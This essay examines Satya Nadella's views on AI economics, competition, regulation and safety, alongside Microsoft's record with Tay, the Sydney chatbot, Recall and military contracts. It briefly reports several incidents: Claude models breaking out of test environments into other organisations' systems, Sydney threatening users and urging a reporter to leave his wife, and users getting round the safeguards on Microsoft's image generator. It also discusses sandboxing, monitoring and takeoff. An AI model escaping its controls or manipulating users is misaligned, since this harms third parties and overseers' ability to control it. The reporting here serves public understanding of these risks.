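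The formula makes more sense as two goals, more tokens per dollar and more tokens per watt. Taken literally, it gives two identical data centres half the score of one, because together they produce twice the tokens for twice the money and twice the power.

Neither goal accounts for whether the tokens are useful. A model that writes 10,000 tokens to reach an answer scores no worse than one that needs 500, and a cheap model that fails three times before it succeeds may cost more than an expensive one that succeeds the first time. In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (December 2026), Nadella proposed comparing the cost of AI with a result that a firm can verify, and wrote that any use of AI without a clear path to such a result "is a cost, not an asset". This measure is better for customers but much harder to calculate for a whole data centre.

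### If AI gets cheaper, will people spend more on it?

More efficient AI could also hurt a company that sells computing. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a strong model that was cheap to run, and technology shares fell because investors feared the world would need fewer chips. Nadella responded on social media by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power.

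The argument depends on how much use grows. If the price of a token falls tenfold, total spending rises only if people use more than ten times as many tokens. Spending would double with twenty times the use and halve with five times. The same arithmetic applies to electricity if each token needs a tenth as much.

Dwarkesh Patel doubted that demand would respond so strongly. At two cents per million tokens, he said, AI was already so cheap that he would rather pay 100 times as much for something smarter. Nadella answered that AI had to get both better and cheaper. In India, he said, Microsoft had sold few copies of its database software when customers had to buy licences and servers, but the market became far larger once they could rent by the hour. He thought cheap tokens for healthcare could have a similar effect in poor countries.

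Microsoft's results since then fit his prediction, as software has become more efficient while customers still want more computing than Microsoft can supply. But the results don't prove it, because models also became much more capable in those two years, and some of the growth would have come even if prices hadn't fallen.

In his December essay, Nadella advises firms to send routine work to small models, and to use "decision engines", fast classifiers that choose among fixed options, where they don't need a language model. Firms that take this advice will spend less on each existing task. Microsoft's sales would then depend on firms finding enough new tasks, which is why he also urges them to redesign work built around the limits of human time and attention.

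### Social permission

If Nadella is right about the Jevons paradox, better efficiency will not reduce the industry's electricity use and may increase it. He raised the political problem this creates at Davos in January 2026. Energy is scarce, he said, and the industry would quickly lose the "social permission" to turn it into tokens unless the tokens improved health, education, public services and the competitiveness of large and small firms.

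In September 2026, Nadella complained that the AI industry was self-obsessed. The complaint fits this argument, since people who hear AI companies talk mainly about their own models have little reason to give up electricity for them. In a CNN interview that July, Nadella declined to call the boom a bubble but warned that it would end badly if AI did not raise GDP, Stanciuc reported.

The argument holds only if the people who benefit from AI are also the people whose permission the industry needs, and often they are not. A hospital in another state may save money with Copilot, while people living beside the data centre get the construction traffic and worry about their electricity bills. Microsoft seemed to recognise this a week before Davos, when it promised to pay enough for power that its data centres would not raise household bills, to replenish more water than it used and to stop asking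 for local property tax breaks. Those promises address local objections more directly than anything Nadella said on stage, and residents can check them long before GDP figures show whether AI was worth the power.

### Will one model win?

Nadella's preference for a fleet that can run anyone's models makes sense only if several models remain worth using. In February 2025 he told Patel that he did not expect a single winner. Investors had once told him that Amazon had won the cloud, but they were wrong because corporate buyers insist on more than one supplier. He expected buyers to do the same with models, open-source models to hold closed ones in check, and governments not to "sit around" while one private company took over.

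Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a company with AGI could use it to build better AI and so extend its lead. Nadella mostly talked about why running a cloud is difficult and did not rebut the objection.

In November 2025 Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella a more specific version of the question, about a model that could keep learning on the job, as people do, and whose copies worked throughout the economy and pooled what they learned. Nadella conceded that if only one such model was broadly deployed and saw all the data, "that's game set match and you shut shop". He did not expect this to happen in every industry, country and type of customer at once, and compared models to databases, where no single product has displaced the rest.

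He also argued that a company that makes models could suffer a "winner's curse", doing the expensive research only for an open-source copy to turn the result into a commodity. But Dylan Patel had evidence that competition had not yet made the best models cheap. He said Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from well below 40% to more than 60% during 2025, even as more Chinese open-source models appeared.

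By June 2026 Nadella sounded less sure that the market would take care of this. He warned against a few powerful firms "eating up the economy" (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized*). He also compared AI with the early years of globalisation (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*). Globalisation made many countries richer overall, but some towns lost the industries they depended on. He fears that AI could similarly hollow out whole industries if they hand their expertise to the companies that make models.

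His remedy is for each firm to build up token capital alongside its employees' skills. To do this, he said on the July earnings call, a firm should keep its harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) separate from the model. The firm's knowledge then stays in its own systems, and "every model is substitutable". The firm can switch when another model is cheaper or when its current one refuses a task, and it can train a replacement on its own records. The December essay gives the example of Unilever, which began processing trade claims with a leading model and collected data on how the work went. It then tuned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nadella writes that these matched the leading model on Unilever's own benchmark at a fraction of the cost.

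The Unilever example is good evidence about well-defined work, because processing a claim doesn't become harder when a lab releases a new model. It is weaker evidence about research or strategy, where a firm with the second-best model might lose to a competitor with the best.

In his November 2026 warning about Anthropic, Nadella took the worry to its extreme, an economy with in effect one firm, which is the scenario he had conceded a year earlier. If one company's model learns how every customer does its work, that company could sell almost anything its customers sell. His view had changed a great deal since February 2025, when he treated buyers' caution as enough to prevent a single winner. His repeated warnings to buyers suggest he no longer relied on that caution.

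### Microsoft's stake in the argument

In *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, Hunt (2026) called the December essay a strong argument but a convenient one for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Hood made much the same point in July, telling investors that demand for Azure was growing "no matter what model is chosen". If models become interchangeable, profits move to the companies that run them and store the data around them, and Microsoft does both.

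Nadella's advice could also leave customers dependent on Microsoft instead of on a model provider. He told the two Patels in November 2025 that a company that "wins the scaffolding", meaning the software around the model, would have the data to build or adapt a model of its own. Microsoft is in that position with Office and GitHub. A customer whose harness, memory and security controls all run on Microsoft's products can change models easily but will find it much harder to replace Microsoft.

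Microsoft has been making its own models too. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to run a new division called Microsoft AI (MAI). It also hired most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection, and paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. When Dwarkesh Patel asked why the division's early text model was well behind the leading ones, Nadella said he did not want to spend computing power duplicating the GPT models he could already use. But the October 2025 contract had left Microsoft free to pursue AGI by itself, and he promised a "world-class superintelligence team".

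By July 2026 MAI had released more than a dozen models, including its first reasoning model. Microsoft reported that a small MAI coding model matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at much lower cost, and that an MAI voice model had cut processor costs in one business product by 89%. Microsoft chose these examples, and they concern narrow tasks, but they show it following Nadella's advice by using cheap models for routine work and buying the best ones for the rest.

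Some of those come from Anthropic. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. In turn, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. The deal fitted Nadella's claim that there would be several winners, and it reduced Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI. It also meant that part of Azure's future revenue would come from a company Microsoft was helping to finance. Herrera reported that Anthropic's commitment has since grown to at least $44.9 billion, payable between November 2026 and May 2033 whether or not it uses the computing. Microsoft recorded a gain of $3.2 billion on its stake in Anthropic in one quarter of 2026.

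When Nadella warned about becoming an affiliate of Anthropic, he was talking about a company that is Microsoft's supplier, customer and competitor, and in which Microsoft has invested. If Anthropic dominated office work, Microsoft would lose sales of its own software but gain as a shareholder and cloud provider. That makes the warning somewhat more credible than an ordinary attack on a rival, although Microsoft's software business is worth far more to it than its stake in Anthropic.

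### What competition authorities found

Regulators have worried about concentration too. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories, including Microsoft's with OpenAI. They warned that such deals could restrict other developers' access to computing and talent, make it harder for a laboratory to change clouds, and give the cloud company sensitive information that its competitors lack. They did not accuse Microsoft of breaking the law.

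Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent more than a year considering whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. The CMA said this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. It had also examined Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, which it treated as a merger but cleared in September 2024 because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

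After a separate inquiry into cloud computing, the CMA concluded in July 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon each had significant market power in Britain and that very few customers changed provider in any year. This is the finding most relevant to Nadella's advice. In his December essay, he imagines a firm adopting a new model and dropping it two days later, but the firm would probably still be paying the same cloud company.

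## What does he say about safety and regulation, and how has Microsoft acted?

Since June 2016, when Slate published his essay "The Partnership of the Future", Nadella has mostly described AI as equipment that people own and direct. He wrote that people should argue less about whether AI is good or evil and more about the values of those who build it. He said AI must assist humanity, be transparent, respect privacy and people's dignity, guard against bias, and let people undo unintended harm. He thought people might accept a computer's diagnosis or legal decision but would still expect a human to be accountable for it.

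In his 2017 book *Hit Refresh*, Nadella wrote that "one might also say that we're birthing a new species", with an intelligence that might have no upper limit. When Patel read him the line in February 2025, Nadella remarked that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had used the same term more recently. But he said that trust had to come "before we claim it is something as big as a species". Patel asked twice whether he expected superhuman intelligence during his time as chief executive, and Nadella responded first by talking about the law and then by talking about wages.

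The name Copilot reflects the role Nadella prefers for AI. In 2023 he described a move from autopilot to copilot. Older AI, such as the software that ranks a news feed, worked on people without their noticing, whereas the new kind would help a person who stayed in charge. Agents that work unsupervised for hours fit that description less well. Nadella told Patel that he imagined a new kind of inbox where agents would report exceptions and ask for instructions, which would make the person more like a manager than a pilot. By June 2026 Microsoft had an always-on personal agent called Scout, and Nadella was denying that the company wanted to use it to get people addicted to AI, according to Okemwa (2026), in *Satya Nadella denies claims Microsoft wants to “make people addicted" to AI*.

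In November 2026, Nadella told reporters that he did not think leading models such as Anthropic's Claude were conscious. He said he followed Suleyman's view that companies should not give models rights or, as Anthropic does, treat them as if they might have moral status. Suleyman thinks Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control, according to *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026). But Suleyman would consider rights for models if he saw evidence that they were conscious, according to *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026). Nadella was less firm. He called the issue "a good debate" and said he was not dogmatic about it, according to Slashdot.

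An AI system could do things its owners never wanted even if it isn't conscious. Nadella seemed to accept this at the same event, when he said that "the model has no limits" and "can take over the government". He was warning about monopoly, but the AI he described is much closer to the new species of 2017 than to a copilot.

### Courts before takeoff

Nadella gave his fullest argument about safety in the February 2025 interview. It has four steps:

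1. Even the most powerful AI works with authority that some person has delegated to it.
2. The law gives property, rights and liability to people, so a person or company has to answer for what the AI does.
3. No society will let someone escape blame by saying "AI did that", so nobody can deploy a system unless someone agrees to cover the damage.
4. The courts and the public will therefore block uncontrolled systems before the world has to face a "takeoff", in which AI improves too fast for people to keep control.

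The first three steps describe the market for business software fairly well. A bank, for example, will not let an AI agent move customers' money until its lawyers know who pays for mistakes. The fourth step is much weaker, because companies are held liable only after the harm is done, and the threat of a lawsuit makes them careful only about damage they could be made to pay for. Microsoft could compensate customers for leaked records, but no company could compensate the world for a pandemic, and much smaller damages would bankrupt a start-up.

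The argument also assumes that the danger begins when a company deploys a system to customers. But a takeoff could begin inside a laboratory, where developers use a model to build its successor and no customer has asked who is liable. A mild version of this problem occurred in 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. A rule about who may deploy the models would not have helped, because they were still being tested.

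Patel objected that some country might have a more permissive legal system. Nadella replied that rogue states and cyber criminals would exist, but that human society at large would care, and "we know how to deal with rogue states and rogue actors today". But North Korea built nuclear weapons under heavy sanctions, and its hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Punishment also requires knowing who was responsible, which is often hard with cyberattacks. Nadella did allow that takeoff "may be a real problem", but he expected the legal problem to come first. He gave little reason to think that solving the legal problem would also solve takeoff.

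Nadella relied on technical controls as well as courts. He said Microsoft sets aside computing power for alignment, the work of making a model pursue what people intend. It would also have to monitor AI systems while they run, as it already monitors ordinary software for cyberattacks. It could limit an agent's permissions by keeping it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and controlling where its code can run. He suggested that giving AI a physical body should require extra assurance. Patel objected that agents with web search were already outside the sandbox, and Nadella answered that a company could still control what they did there. When Patel asked what minimum assurance he would want before an agent ran a large company, Nadella listed kinds of control but didn't say how reliable they had to be.

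These safeguards are more convincing than the legal argument because they can work before anyone gets hurt and do not require a well-behaved model. Nadella has since emphasised them more. In October 2026 he called for human oversight, tamper-proof logs and independent audits instead of trust in the model itself, according to Free Press Journal's *'Trust The Model The Least'*. In November Microsoft and organisations from several industries launched an AI Transparency Initiative. Microsoft (2026) explained that organisations can observe much of the activity around AI models but often cannot reconstruct what happened after a request. Until they can, courts will struggle to assign the liability that Nadella's argument depends on.

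### What he has asked of governments

In May 2023 Nadella went to the White House with the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss AI risks with Vice President Kamala Harris. That September he attended a closed Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Schumer said everyone in the room raised a hand, but the executives disagreed about what the rules should be. Microsoft had made more specific proposals in May, when its president, Brad Smith, called for licences for developers of the most capable models and emergency brakes on AI that runs critical infrastructure.

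In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before it was removed. Nadella told NBC News that the images were "alarming and terrible" and that "we have to act". He said technology companies had to put guardrails on their products, and that law enforcement and platforms together could govern more than people thought. He was right about guardrails, but Microsoft's own had not been good enough. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's image generator, Designer, among other tools, and Microsoft then closed some of the loopholes they had exploited. A Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, said he had warned the company in December about ways around the safeguards on the underlying OpenAI model. Microsoft replied that the techniques he reported did not get past the filters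 in its own products.

In June 2026 Nadella told the Wall Street Journal that executives in his industry could not announce that "all white-collar jobs are gone", add that AI might be a weapon, and then ask for all the electricity. Bellamy (2026), in *Microsoft CEO wants people to shut up about AI*, took this as a wish for less honesty about the harms, and pointed out that Microsoft's own Suleyman had recently predicted that AI would soon perform most professional tasks. Nadella may also have meant, more reasonably, that companies should not expect public support for something they describe as a disaster. But if the warnings are true, the public needs to hear them even if they make data centres harder to build.

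Stan (2026) reported in *Brad Smith* that, a month later, Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, after it had abruptly used export controls against Anthropic and OpenAI. This was the position of Microsoft, which had once asked for licensing.

Nadella went further in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development because people might lose control of it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis backed Amodei, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026). On 13 September Nadella wrote on X that if AI is "not helping humanity and under human control, it's not worth pursuing". *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) also covered the statement, which concerned superintelligence,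 meaning AI far more capable than people. Nadella supported "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right, and "embedded evaluators", outside testers who would work inside the laboratories.

The next day he told employees in a memo that as the risks rose, people should take as much time as they needed, because otherwise they would lose their licence to operate, according to IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告：AI必须处于人类控制之下* (2026). He compared this pacing to the research and testing before any product release. This is milder than an industry-wide slowdown, and he set no threshold at which Microsoft would stop.

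In the same statement on X, he called for the industry to "accelerate and spread the benefits" of AI, according to IANS's *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity* (2026). He could consistently want slower research and faster adoption of existing models. This would also suit Microsoft's cloud business. His wish for open-source models to thrive at the frontier is harder to reconcile with human control. Embedded evaluators can test such a model before its release, but once people have downloaded it, nobody can monitor every copy or recall it.

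### The accord Microsoft did not sign

Microsoft did not sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, although Nadella attended the lunch where other chief executives agreed to it. Amazon did not sign either, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). President Trump signed it with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI.

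Under the accord, Mascellino reported, companies that train and deploy leading models promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties or timetable.

Microsoft has not publicly explained why it didn't sign the accord. It may have thought the text was badly drafted, or that it applied mainly to companies at the frontier, though Microsoft trains models too. Its decision does not show that it opposes audits, and it had joined earlier voluntary commitments on AI safety in 2023 and 2024. But in October Nadella publicly recommended independent audits, which Microsoft, unlike the six signatories, had not promised under the accord.

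### Tay and Sydney

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Peter Lee, a research executive, apologised and said Microsoft had tested Tay under many conditions but had made a "critical oversight" about this kind of coordinated attack. Nadella wrote to the team, "Keep pushing, and know that I am with you." That was a humane response to a mistake that did little lasting damage.

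Microsoft had less excuse seven years later, when Nadella launched a Bing chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4 in February 2023. He announced that "the race starts today", meaning the race with Google in search. Within days the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, had threatened users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations confused the model, and it limited users to five questions per session. It also argued that it could learn about such problems only by letting the public use the product.

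Microsoft could have learned about some of these problems earlier. Users in India had complained of rude replies from a test version in late 2022. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had run tests there before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved them. Microsoft first denied that those tests used GPT-4, then confirmed that some had used an early version without the board's prior review. Skipping that review is a worse sign than the chatbot's behaviour.

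### The ethics and society team

In March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team. The team helped designers and engineers turn the company's AI principles into product features. It had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. Platformer obtained a recording in which John Montgomery, a vice president, explained the reorganisation to the team. He said Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were putting heavy pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed".

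Microsoft answered that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which sets company rules, and that the total number of people doing this work had grown. In May 2023 it put the number at nearly 350, more than a third of them full-time. Responsible AI work at Microsoft therefore continued, but the cut removed people whose job was to question a product while others were still designing it, just as the company was hurrying to release products.

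The remaining programme requires teams to submit a project for extra review if it could affect someone's legal position or access to services, cause injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report counts 67 operations in 2024 by its AI red team, whose members attack systems to find weaknesses before release. That figure measures effort, and outsiders would learn more from how often a review delayed or stopped a product.

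In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models, which it called "humanist", and asked the public to comment. The code applies to the models Microsoft makes itself. Much of what Copilot does still depends on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which follow their own makers' rules.

### Security first, then Recall

Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, after Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials. In April 2024 a US government review board blamed the breach on "a cascade of security failures" at Microsoft and called its security culture inadequate. Nadella responded on 3 May with a memo telling all staff that if they faced a choice between security and another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security."

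On 20 May Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent pictures of the screen so users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft stressed that the pictures stayed on the user's computer. Security researchers soon found that a test version kept text extracted from the pictures in an unencrypted database, where malicious software could copy months of someone's private messages and bank details. Critics asked how the feature could have passed a review under the new policy.

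On 7 June Microsoft said Recall would be off unless users turned it on, and that it would encrypt the database and require users to prove their identity. A week later it postponed the release. Recall reached the public in April 2025 with these protections. The episode suggests that nobody had applied the new rule in Nadella's memo to a product about to launch until outsiders embarrassed the company into doing so. It does not show that engineers ignored him, because they must have begun the work long before the memo. Microsoft also made part of its senior executives' pay depend on security, which gives the rule more force than a memo can.

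### Military customers

Nadella has publicly defended Microsoft's military work. In November 2018 the company won a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for the US Army, which wanted to use it to make soldiers more lethal. In an open letter, employees demanded that Microsoft cancel the contract and said they had not signed up to develop weapons. Nadella told CNN in February 2019 that Microsoft was "not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". The programme struggled, and in February 2025 Microsoft arranged to hand it to the defence company Anduril. Nadella told Patel that month that he was excited to see what Anduril would do with "a fantastic use case".

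His principle determines who may buy the technology but not how they may use it. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Nadella had met the unit's commander in late 2021, but Microsoft said he had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store. Employees and outside campaigners had been protesting against the company's Israeli contracts for more than a year, and Microsoft fired several workers who protested at its offices and events.

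Microsoft had said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that Israel's military used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. It opened a second review after the Guardian's report, and in September Smith said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story. Microsoft cut off the unit's access to certain storage and AI services but kept its other work with the Israeli military. Smith said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. This policy adds a limit to Nadella's 2019 position because it also applies to elected governments.

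The case also shows a limit of the monitoring that Nadella proposes as a safeguard. Smith credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself, because it had promised not to look at its customers' data. A cloud company can watch for intruders and malfunctioning models, but it is much less likely to detect misuse by a customer whose software is working as the customer intended.
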